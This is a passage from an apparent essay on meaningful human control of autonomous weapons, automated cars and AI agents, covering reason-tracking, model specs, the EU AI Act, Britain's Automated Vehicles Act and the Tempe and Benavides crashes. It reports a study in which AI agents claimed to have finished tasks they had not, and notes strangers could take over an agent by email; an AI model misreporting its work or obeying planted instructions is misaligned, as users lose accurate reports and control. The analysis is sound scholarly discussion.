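Commanders have more time than pilots do in an emergency, but they may need to know much more. Dan Saxon lists six things a general must consider before sending out an autonomous weapon, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reproduce his list. The right-hand column below is not part of Saxon's list and is a guess at who would have the answers.

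| What the general must consider | Who probably knows |
|---|---|
| The weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be in the area | Testers for the weapon; intelligence staff for the civilians |
| Whether it can comply with the laws of war in this particular battlespace | Nobody, until testers, lawyers and intelligence staff compare what they know |
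| Whether the mission or conditions call for closer human supervision | Planners, with advice from testers |
| Whether the general or staff could deactivate it immediately | Engineers and communications staff |
| Whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over | Software engineers and intelligence staff |
| How well trained its operators are | Their instructors and unit |

The second item raises the same problem as the low-sun example. Testers may know that the weapon confuses tractors with tanks, and intelligence staff may know that farmers are harvesting this week, but neither group can recognise the danger to the farmers without the other's information.

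Saxon expected such weapons to add to the demands on a general's "already taxed mental capacity". Generals can consult specialists, as they already consult lawyers, but they have to ask the right question. If a general asks whether the weapon is reliable, testers may truthfully say yes, meaning that it was reliable in the desert where they tested it. The general would learn more by asking where they tested it and what it got wrong there.

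### One person or a team

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that tracing needs one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. Their example of the programmers who didn't warn the commanders supports this view. A person with both kinds of understanding could act without waiting to be warned and could not assume that someone else was dealing with the problem.

One reason to rely on a team is that large systems may be too complicated for any one person to understand completely. Even the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX, an obvious candidate for full understanding, lacked some of the most important facts. Carrying out a joint plan may not require anyone to have that understanding. *Representing Strategies* (2016) argues that each member of a group needs to know only their own part of its strategy, and that no one has to be able to identify the whole.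 *Group Knowledge and Individual Introspection* (2023) studies people who can know something without realising that they know it. In some groups of such people, one member can reproduce every inference that anyone else makes, while in others this takes two members reasoning together.

Some recent work on AI also supports the view that control is shared. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which examines drone swarms in disaster response, calls control of a swarm "necessarily distributed and multi-layered". *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* supports treating control as a collaborative achievement that depends on people's roles, their access to information and whether they have the right to intervene.

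The formal results show that a team can succeed even if no member knows everything, but they don't explain how the team arrives at a plan whose parts fit together. The three suppliers of car parts each knew their own part and followed their own standards, but the fleet still exceeded its safety limit.

A team could probably fulfil the purpose of tracing if its members had shared what they know and one of them had the job of working out what it meant for the planned use. That person would have to understand the conclusion, for example that the weapon may attack tractors during the harvest, and accept responsibility for acting on it. They wouldn't have to understand every line of code or repeat every test. The original definition is similar in that it requires an understanding of what the system can do and what effects it may have, not of every detail of how it works. The person would still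 depend on what others told them, so they would need the authority to demand a new test or stop the launch.

The scoring method for automated cars would likewise have to check whether the people whose scores it combines had ever spoken to each other.

### When the makers do not know either

Pooling knowledge helps only if the group already has the necessary facts between them, and with an AI agent it may not. In Baum and colleagues' example, the agent working for the head of a research group also declines meetings. Each refusal seems reasonable, because the slot is taken or the request came late. Over a week, however, the agent turns away a disproportionate number of students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would object to this pattern but did not foresee it, and the company that built the agent knows nothing about these students.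 Even if they had told each other everything they knew beforehand, they could still have missed the problem.

Baum and colleagues propose repeatedly looking through the records for patterns and then revising the agent's instructions. In the example, the user might discover a commitment to students that had seemed too obvious to write down.

For this to work, the system has to accept instructions given as reasons that can have exceptions, keep records that a person can read and not only a machine, and apply revisions quickly. The records also have to be true. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when they had not. A user who checked only those reports would have wrongly believed that the tasks were done.

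Like a system of incident reports, the method has the weakness that some harm happens first. If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, finding the pattern later won't undo the disclosure. The user can tell the agent to ask before sharing any manuscript, but only if they have already thought of that danger. Baum and colleagues accept that current systems may not meet their conditions. If high-risk agents cannot be overseen effectively unless those conditions are met, Baum and colleagues want people to postpone using such agents rather than lower the standard.

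Baum and colleagues hold users answerable even without fault, including for harm that nobody could foresee. They mean that the people affected may demand an explanation from the user, even if the user is not to blame. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for something only if they had a chance, in that situation, to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener that an earlier chance to take precautions against that *type* of harm is enough.

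The reply depends on how broadly one describes the type. Almost every user has had a chance to guard against "harm to people who write to me", but few have had a chance to guard against one strange sequence of messages. Even if the reply succeeds, it treats answering for a system as separate from controlling it. On Baker's argument, a user who could not have known what the agent would do did not control that outcome, even if the user is willing to explain it.

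The company that provides the agent is answerable if the software misinterprets sound instructions or fails to follow them. Baum and colleagues think that user and provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. But they leave aside cases where several people oversee an agent together, which are common in large organisations. In a hospital, for instance, a doctor might set an agent's purposes while the computing department sets its permissions and keeps its records. The doctor would recognise a harmful pattern in the records but might never see them, and the computing staff could read every entry without realising that anything was wrong.

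## Whose reasons a system should follow when people disagree

Even if the doctor and the computing department in that hospital tell each other everything they know, they may still disagree about what the agent should do. The doctor may want it to send test results to an outside specialist at once, while the computing staff want it to ask before any file leaves the building. The tracking condition requires the agent to respond to the relevant human reasons, but it doesn't specify whose reasons those are. Santoni de Sio and colleagues think society has to make most of that choice, and that nobody should fix the answer permanently.

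### From braking now to obeying the law

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness*, tried to put the candidates in order, using the example of dual-mode cars, which a person can drive or which can drive themselves under supervision. John Michon's 1985 model from traffic psychology divides driving into three levels: planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and operating the wheel and pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think a car must do more than respond to people on any one of these levels to be under their control. Otherwise, someone who only picked the destination would count as controlling a process they don't understand. Software could also count as a controller, although nobody can hold it responsible.

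The philosophy of action distinguishes between *proximal* and *distal* reasons. A car steers right because its driver wants to leave the motorway, but also because the driver wants to get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. All of these reasons explain the same movement. Proximal reasons, such as wanting to steer right immediately, are simple and close to what the car does. Distal reasons, such as wanting to get home, are more general and affect the car only through more proximal ones. Reasons can also come from people other than the driver, including designers, companies and lawmakers. A speed limit, for example, is a distal reason that belongs to the state.

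Only the order of the reasons matters, not the time between them. If someone on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars away from a crater, the signal takes about 14 minutes to arrive, but their wish to avoid the crater is still the most proximal reason. People can have a distal reason without any proximal ones. For example, train passengers want to reach their station but have no opinion about when the train should brake.

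The scale shows how a car can respond perfectly to its driver's commands and still not do what the driver wants. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his proximal reasons. But he wanted to leave the driving to the car and still arrive safely. The car failed to keep him safe in two ways. Its sensors missed the lorry, and earlier it had not recognised that a driver who ignored repeated warnings was in no position to take over. It could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control. A car can also respond perfectly to a proximal reason while breaking the law, for example by accelerating to 70 km/h in a 50 zone when the driver presses the pedal.

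They illustrate how designers could use the scale with two rules:

1. Follow a proximal reason unless a more distal one speaks against it.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

In the first story, Lucy is driving manually in thick fog and doesn't see a wrecked car in her lane. Her car swerves around it because her intention to go straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John then reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help but would rather go home, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, because the legal duty to rescue is more distal than his plan.

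This policy puts safety and social rules above individual freedom. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't insist on it, and they note that designers could favour proximal reasons instead. The rules are also flawed because distance from the action is a poor measure of importance. Suppose a passenger feels ill and wants to stop, but stopping would make them miss a meeting that matters for their career. The career plan is more distal, so under the first rule the car would drive on. The rules work for Lucy because almost everyone agrees that her safety matters more than her wish to keep going straight.

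### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that someone acts on, such as being late. A *normative reason* counts for or against an action whether or not anyone acts on it. A child hidden behind a parked van gives a driver a normative reason to slow down, even if the driver does not know the child is there.

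Veluwenkamp argues that a system must track normative reasons. This fits the theory of guidance control, from which the tracking condition comes. A compulsive thief acts on a motive but lacks control because he cannot respond to good reasons not to steal. Most work on the tracking condition has been written as if it concerned people's actual intentions and plans. Like normative reasons, these are not easy to identify. In preliminary research, Santoni de Sio and colleagues found that drivers' intentions don't always match their actions, so designers would have to decide which of the two the car should follow.

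If a system follows actual reasons, a user's instruction counts simply because the user gave it, even if it is mistaken or malicious. Other people's wishes may outweigh it, but the user remains one of the people in charge. If the system follows normative reasons, the instruction counts only if it has some merit. The user is then more like an adviser, whose opinion is useful evidence about what the system should do.

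Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, tests the normative view with two passengers. One wants revenge on a neighbour and tells the car to run over the neighbour's flower bed. The car should surely refuse. The other, a gambling addict, tells the car to drive to a casino, where the addict will lose the money saved for a child's education. This is a terrible decision, but it is much less clear that the car should refuse.

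The objection applies to drivers, manufacturers and legislators as well as the gambler, since they can all be wrong about what they ought to do. A system that tracked only normative reasons, meaning the reasons people ought to have, could override all these people and still pass the test for human control. Somebody also has to program or train the system to recognise good reasons, so in practice it would follow its maker's opinion of what those reasons are.

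Defenders of the normative view can reply that a person's choice is often itself a good reason. Adults are entitled to run their own lives, so the car should take the gambler to the casino. This reply gives users back much of their say, but the maker still decides how much weight their choices get. Kozlovski considers a firmer safeguard, the moral operating domain that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. Its limits could forbid the car to drive onto lawns except in an emergency, which would protect the neighbour's flowers. They could also forbid it to judge where passengers want to go, so the gambler would still reach the casino.

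Normative reasons also make it harder to say who is in control. On some moral theories, whatever makes the world better gives everyone the same reason to act. If a car brakes because a death would be bad, this reason belongs no more to the driver than to the designer, so tracking it doesn't identify a responsible person. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons come with a role. The head of a research group has to protect unpublished work as a member of the institution and make time for students as their supervisor. An agent that respects these duties tracks the head's reasons in particular. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only where someone has such a role. Their answer also means that students who write to the agent count only through the head's duties towards them.

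Even a complete list of good reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. It may be that neither career is better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski thinks the proximity scale overlooks such cases. A program advising an officer on how to deal with a mutiny could give every consideration a number and calculate the best response, but the calculation would be falsely precise.

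This criticism is only partly fair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who need only an order of reasons, not exact values. But an order doesn't help when two reasons are equally close to the action, or when the more distant one is not more important. If several options are acceptable, there is a good case for letting the user choose, since nobody else's judgement would be better.

### A hurried driver and a cyclist

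An invented case shows what is at stake. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, where it could pass with at most 1.6 metres to spare. Four parties have different reasons:

- **The driver** is late and wants to overtake at 60 km/h.
- **The state** has set a speed limit of 50 km/h and requires cars to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres.
- **The manufacturer** has added a safety margin, so the car passes cyclists only at 30 km/h or less and with at least 2 metres to spare. The research organisation SINTEF describes settings of this kind, such as an update that gives a vehicle a low top speed and makes it keep further away from others.
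- **The cyclist** has a child on the back and wants nobody to overtake until the road widens.

Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) point out in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* that people who ride in automated cars have chosen to do so, while cyclists and pedestrians have no choice about encountering them.

| Rule | What the car does | Reasons it leaves untracked |
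|---|---|---|
| The nearest person decides | Overtakes at 60 km/h | The law, the manufacturer's margin, the cyclist's wish and the driver's own plan to arrive safely |
| Law first, then the driver | Overtakes at 50 km/h, leaving 1.6 metres | The manufacturer's margin, the cyclist's wish and the rest of the driver's hurry |
| Each party is sovereign within set bounds | Waits until it can leave 2 metres, then passes at 30 km/h | The driver's hurry, however serious, and that of anyone stuck behind |

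Another problem with the first rule is that the cyclist is just as near as the driver, and the car follows the driver only because the driver controls its pedal.

Putting the law first protects the cyclist from the worst outcome. But traffic law is general and doesn't address the concerns of nervous parents. It can also be too strict if a machine applies it literally. Mecacci and colleagues note that human drivers may break a traffic rule to avoid a greater danger, provided the breach is proportionate and they can justify it afterwards. A court might excuse a driver for going 60 km/h on an empty road to get a badly injured passenger to hospital, but this car would never go that fast.

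Under the third rule, the state sets the outer limits, the manufacturer can set stricter ones, and the driver decides everything that remains, such as whether to wait or take another road. The cyclist decides where and how fast to ride. This rule gives the best result here, and an exception for real emergencies would remove its worst failure. Yet the cyclist got what they wanted only because the manufacturer happened to choose a generous margin. With a margin of 1.5 metres, the car would have overtaken. The cyclist had no say in that margin, so the rule's fairness depends on the people who set the limits.

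### Coordination in mixed traffic

This problem arises on a larger scale in *mixed traffic*, where automated cars share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Mecacci and colleagues start from three strategies described by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids.

One proposal is to make automated cars drive more like people. Other people could then predict them better, and pedestrians would be less tempted to step out in front of a car because they could no longer count on it always stopping. But if the cars copied human speeding, their programmers would in effect be legalising something an elected legislature had forbidden.

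Another option is to make people behave more like machines, using speed limiters, alcohol locks or even wearable devices that buzz when a pedestrian is in danger. This reduces people's freedom and privacy, and is particularly unfair to people outside the cars. A European Commission expert group recommended that automated vehicles adapt to vulnerable road users instead of expecting those users to adapt.

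The last option is to hand difficult situations back to the driver. This makes it easier to say who is accountable, but drivers may be unable to take over in time, and the manufacturer can use them as scapegoats.

Mecacci and colleagues want designers to ask who should control which part of the traffic system, and when. Their example is a zebra crossing with four levels:

4. the road authority
3. the vehicle's designers
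2. drivers and passengers
1. pedestrians and other vulnerable road users

One proposed rule is that the system follows the lowest level *in good standing*. A level is in good standing if it respects the reasons of every higher level that is itself in good standing.

If a pedestrian crosses lawfully, level 1 is in good standing and the car stops. A driver who tries to keep going loses control of the car. If a pedestrian stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, level 1 is no longer in good standing, so the driver may sound the horn or steer carefully around them. But the driver can't hit the pedestrian, because the road authority's concern for safety still applies. On the narrow road, the cyclist is riding lawfully, so a car that followed this rule would wait.

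The scheme handles these cases sensibly, but the proximity scale explains less of the result than it seems to. Pedestrians and drivers are about equally close to what the car does. Mecacci and colleagues put pedestrians first because pedestrians are more vulnerable and lose more when they lack control, and acknowledge that this is a normative decision. The road authority can also never lose its standing, because no level is above it, so a bad traffic rule would override everyone else's good reasons.

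Mecacci and colleagues argue that giving pedestrians control doesn't take it away from anyone else as long as everybody's interests are aligned. That is true, but people need a rule for when interests conflict, and in those cases the system withdraws control from whoever has gone against the levels above. They also suggest allowing some speeding where safety is less at risk. Unless the road authority gives permission, this is hard to reconcile with their own complaint about programmers who legalise speeding.

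The car would also have to distinguish a pedestrian who is blocking the road from one who walks slowly because of a disability. Mecacci and colleagues expect that clever road layouts and physical barriers could reduce the need for such judgements. They offer the crossing as a sketch and have not tested it.

### How makers of AI models rank instructions

Companies already use rankings of this kind for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company wants its models to behave. Instructions can come from OpenAI, from users, and from *developers*, who build products on its models and so are often the deployers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains the "chain of command" for these instructions. Every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model is meant to follow the one with the higher level.

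| Type of rule | Examples | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rules | No help with catastrophic or direct physical harm; no undermining of the chain of command; extra protection for under-18s | Only OpenAI |
| Defaults that need an explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity | Developers and users |
| Defaults that can also shift with context | Tone and style | Developers and users |

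Users can change much of a model's default behavior. The model should normally insult a user who asks for insults for fun, even though it avoids abuse by default. It should write a business plan for a tobacco company without lecturing the user on ethics. It should not help anyone make a bomb, whatever the developer or user says. When a developer and a user disagree about something the hard rules leave open, the developer's instruction takes priority.

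This resembles the third rule for the car, in which each party is sovereign within set bounds. OpenAI also takes a position on actual and proper reasons. Within the bounds, its models are supposed to follow what people actually ask for. OpenAI doesn't want them to pursue the good of humanity independently. It argues that training them to choose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. The bounds still express OpenAI's judgement about what people ought not to ask for.

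OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It gives more guidance on using judgement in unfamiliar situations while remaining faithful to human direction and oversight. It also changes some defaults and drops most of the detailed style advice. The announcement mentions no change to the order of authority.

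Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Like OpenAI's chain of command, it gives the most weight to the maker, then to businesses that build on the models, then to users, but only as a rough order. Businesses can restrict what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against users' basic interests. Claude is also supposed to refuse seriously unethical requests from Anthropic, though not to resist correction or shutdown. This gives proper reasons a larger role than they have in OpenAI's chain of command.

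OpenAI reports that any employee can comment on the *Model Spec* or propose a change, and that dozens have written parts of it. The company also collects public feedback and has made many changes in response, but a group inside OpenAI gives final approval. The blogger thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that if all the rules are in the chain of command, as they were in an earlier version, whoever holds the top level can change the others.

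Whether such a ranking shares control depends on the decision. Users and developers decide most of what a model does from day to day, and they can steer it much more freely than John could steer his car. By Dennett's definition, they control it within its normal range, but the maker sets that range. Users cannot block a new hard rule, and the maker can change a default that a business has built on. This is closer to delegation than to sharing, because the maker can take the control back.

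Publishing the ranking limits the maker somewhat. OpenAI has promised, for example, never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to make answers deliberately less objective, and outsiders can criticise it if it breaks that promise. They can also tell whether odd behaviour is a fault or a policy. But publishing a ranking does not show that a model follows it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the document, partly because training can teach them the wrong lesson, and has released tests to measure the gap. These tests matter more than the document when judging whether a model meets the tracking condition.

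A company sets the ranking's hard rules, whereas speed limits are set by legislators whom voters can remove. Governments can constrain the company by law, but it would share control more fully if developers, users or an independent body could veto changes.

Outsiders have the weakest position. In the version that thezvi reviewed, "untrusted text" came last, below even the guidelines. A student's message to the research group's agent would probably belong there, as information for the agent to consider rather than an instruction. This ranking is good for security, because otherwise any stranger could take over an agent by sending it an email. But it leaves the student, much like the cyclist, protected by rules that other people wrote. A student who dislikes those rules can't switch to another company's model, as a developer can, or cancel a subscription, as a user can.

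## How law and courts divide duties among makers, users and states

A company can change its own rule that its instructions outrank everyone else's, but it cannot drop a duty that a legislature has given it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of control in American policy on weapons and cars. *Direct control* concerns how much a system depends on a human, for instance whether an operator can override it. *Indirect control* concerns how far people can trust the system to perform properly, which they establish through design and testing. Rules about direct control mostly place duties on the user, while rules about indirect control place them on the maker and whoever checks the maker's work.

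A duty does little good if the person who has it lacks the knowledge or power to carry it out. European and British legislators have tried to match duties to knowledge and power, with mixed success. Two American crashes show what can happen when a court has to decide afterwards who was responsible.

### What the EU AI Act asks of makers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules are for *high-risk* systems, which include programs for hiring staff or scoring credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, and on the deployer. The Act excludes military systems, which states are still discussing at the UN. It also leaves cars almost entirely to separate vehicle legislation, so the articles below would not apply directly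 to the low-sun car, though they would apply to a program that ranks job applicants.

Under Article 13 of the Act, the provider must make the program transparent enough for an employer to interpret its output and use it properly. The program must come with "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions that cover known circumstances that could make it less accurate. If the provider knows that the program misjudges people who have taken career breaks, the instructions should include this.

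Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong;
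- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could do particular harm in those areas.

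Of the five abilities that Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists for human overseers, awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest safeguard, since a general warning barely helped people while they were using the AI in the experiment with dark and light cells. The article doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch, so a provider might satisfy this provision with a training slide. Because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", a regulator could instead ask for tests with real users.

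Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", support them, and monitor the program. If the employer has reason to think that using the program as instructed may be dangerous, it must stop using the program and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

Some of these duties explicitly depend on control. Employers must make sure that the data they feed into the program are relevant and representative, but only to the extent that they control those data. They must also keep the program's automatic records for at least six months, but only if they control the records.

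The manager who reviews the ranking has no separate duty under either article. If that manager is untrained or isn't allowed to reject the program's advice, the employer has broken the rule. Placing the duty on the employer is a sensible response to the finding that personnel professionals hesitated to challenge their employer's guidelines. It also differs from the view that the end user should carry the main responsibility, because the Act requires others to provide a capable overseer.

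### When someone else becomes the provider

People often change AI systems after buying them. Under Article 25, a distributor, deployer or anyone else takes over the provider's duties if they:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modify a high-risk system, which remains high-risk; or
- change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

For example, an employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for rejecting applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. This makes sense in terms of power, since the employer chose the new purpose. But the employer may know very little about how the chatbot works, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system.

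In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments on the information a company must receive when it takes over a provider's legal duties for an AI system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to give the new one enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and access for testing. Companies that supply models or components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the provider on the information and access it needs. Breaking either rule can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller companies face the lower of the two.

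Under a large exception to the first rule, the original provider owes the new one nothing if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The maker of the chatbot could put this in its terms of use, and an employer who ignored the terms would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the maker's help. The exception is fair to a maker who never wanted the chatbot to judge applicants, but it doesn't help the applicants. A separate part of the Act partly closes the gap by requiring makers of general-purpose models to give basic documentation to companies that build on them.

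None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for products such as medical devices. The European Union moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and makers can keep selling new units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

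The amendments also weakened a general duty, in force since February 2025, for companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it sufficiently. Companies must now "support the development" of that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter rule about competent overseers remains, but it applies only to high-risk systems and only from the later dates.

### Suing a maker who has all the information

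The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm. People who have already been harmed need a different kind of law, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. It will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive will still apply to older products.

Product liability does not depend on fault. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless. Even so, proving a defect in a neural network can be close to impossible for someone who has never seen its test results. The directive deals with this in several steps:

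1. If the injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
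3. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must presume that one caused the other.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link, whichever is in doubt, is *likely*.

The maker can try to rebut each presumption. In the low-sun case, an injured passenger could point out that the car had driven into a large trailer in clear weather without braking, and ask for the camera's test reports. The maker would have to hand over the reports that describe the weakness or face a presumption that the car was defective. Either way, it would no longer gain much from knowing more about the car than the passenger does.

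The directive also defines a product as within the "manufacturer's control" for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, itself or through another company. Normally, makers can avoid liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product, but not if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was within their control. Because the designer of the low-sun car could send every car an update at any time, the directive makes the company liable if it fails to send one needed for safety.

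In most cases, a maker is still not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. The defence is hard to apply to Matthias's unpredictable learning machines. The directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and a maker who knows that a lift will sometimes behave oddly can hardly call that behaviour undiscoverable.

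When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. Someone injured by the fleet with three suppliers would not have to work out how to divide the blame among the suppliers of the camera, the software and the brakes.

The directive covers death, injury, psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover discrimination as such, so it would not help the rejected job applicant, and it does not cover careless deployers. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, including claims against deployers, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient harmed because a hospital used a sound program badly must therefore rely on national law.

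### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further than EU law in taking duties away from the user. The government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road in case they need to step in. The government's safety principles must be designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

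Each authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, normally the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must have a good reputation and enough money, and is responsible for ensuring the car keeps meeting the test. The person in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge* while the car drives itself.

| | Ordinary or partly automated car | Authorised car driving itself |
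|---|---|---|
| Who must watch the road | The driver | Nobody in the car |
| Who answers for speeding or a missed red light | The driver, in criminal law | The company, through regulatory penalties |
| What the person in the driving seat must do | Everything | Stay fit to drive, take over when the car asks, and see to matters such as insurance and seat belts |
| Who fixes a recurring fault | The manufacturer, under general product rules | The company, or the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation |

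The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car issues a *transition demand*, a request to take over, and the person doesn't take over within the period allowed. The car must give clear notice and enough time to respond, and must deal safely with a person who doesn't.

The immunity comes from a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The commissions relied on research showing that people find it harder to watch a task passively than to do it themselves. It would be unfair to tell people that they need not watch and then punish them for what they didn't see. The company, by contrast, receives data from all its cars and can correct the same mistake in every one. George and colleagues' steering experiment supports the same conclusion.

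The Act tries to ensure that the state gets the information it needs to do its part. Companies commit a crime if they mislead the government about safety or withhold required safety information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt as a result. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. Such rules might have made it harder for Boeing to keep regulators ignorant about MCAS, although inspectors would still have to understand the information they received.

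But the Act gives no immunity to people who supervise partly automated cars, though they have perhaps the hardest watching job. The low-sun car could not become an authorised vehicle because it depends on a supervising driver, so that driver would keep every duty of an ordinary motorist. Parliament did make it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could confuse people into thinking it drives itself. This deals with one reason drivers stop paying attention, but not with boredom.

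The full scheme is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government planned to have it ready in the second half of 2027.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, in the car. Firlej and Taeihagh report that federal guidance stopped assuming that year that self-driving cars would have a human driver, while some states still required safety drivers.

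The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't decide who is liable, reconstructed the last few seconds. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous path each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict where she was going. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an emergency. But Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and it didn't warn the driver until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before the impact.

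Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the investigators, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the event and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The NTSB named failings by several parties, with very different legal results.

| Party | What the NTSB found | What followed in law |
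|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Did not watch the road because of a mobile phone; this was the probable cause | Charged with negligent homicide in 2020; pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
| Uber | Assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and did too little about complacency | Settled with relatives within days; a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges in 2019 |
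| Arizona | Did not oversee the testing of automated cars sufficiently | No criminal case |
| Herzberg | Crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | None |

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez, the driver, whose whole job was to watch the road, had real control and didn't use it, so it would be wrong to treat Vasquez as nothing more than a moral crumple zone.

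But Uber knew more and could have changed more. Only Uber knew about the one-second delay and could remove it. It had also cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the fatal crash, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking at their phones. After the crash, it removed the delay, put a second person back in the car and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on, all of which it could have done earlier.

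The criminal case focused on the last opportunity to prevent the death. The NTSB's investigation also examined earlier ones, and its findings were more useful for preventing another death, but the agency can only make recommendations. Britain's Act might not have changed the outcome for the driver, because someone who sits in a test car to watch the road and intervene is not a user-in-charge under the Act and could be prosecuted in the same way.

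### Dividing fault in Benavides v. Tesla

Civil courts can divide blame by percentage, which criminal courts usually can't. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot steering and speed control switched on. McGee dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

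McGee had a foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee admitted fault but had expected the car to help if something went wrong. Tesla had reason to know about the danger, because in 2017, after the fatal crash with the white truck, the NTSB had asked it and other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

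On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla:

0.33 × $129 million + $200 million ≈ $243 million

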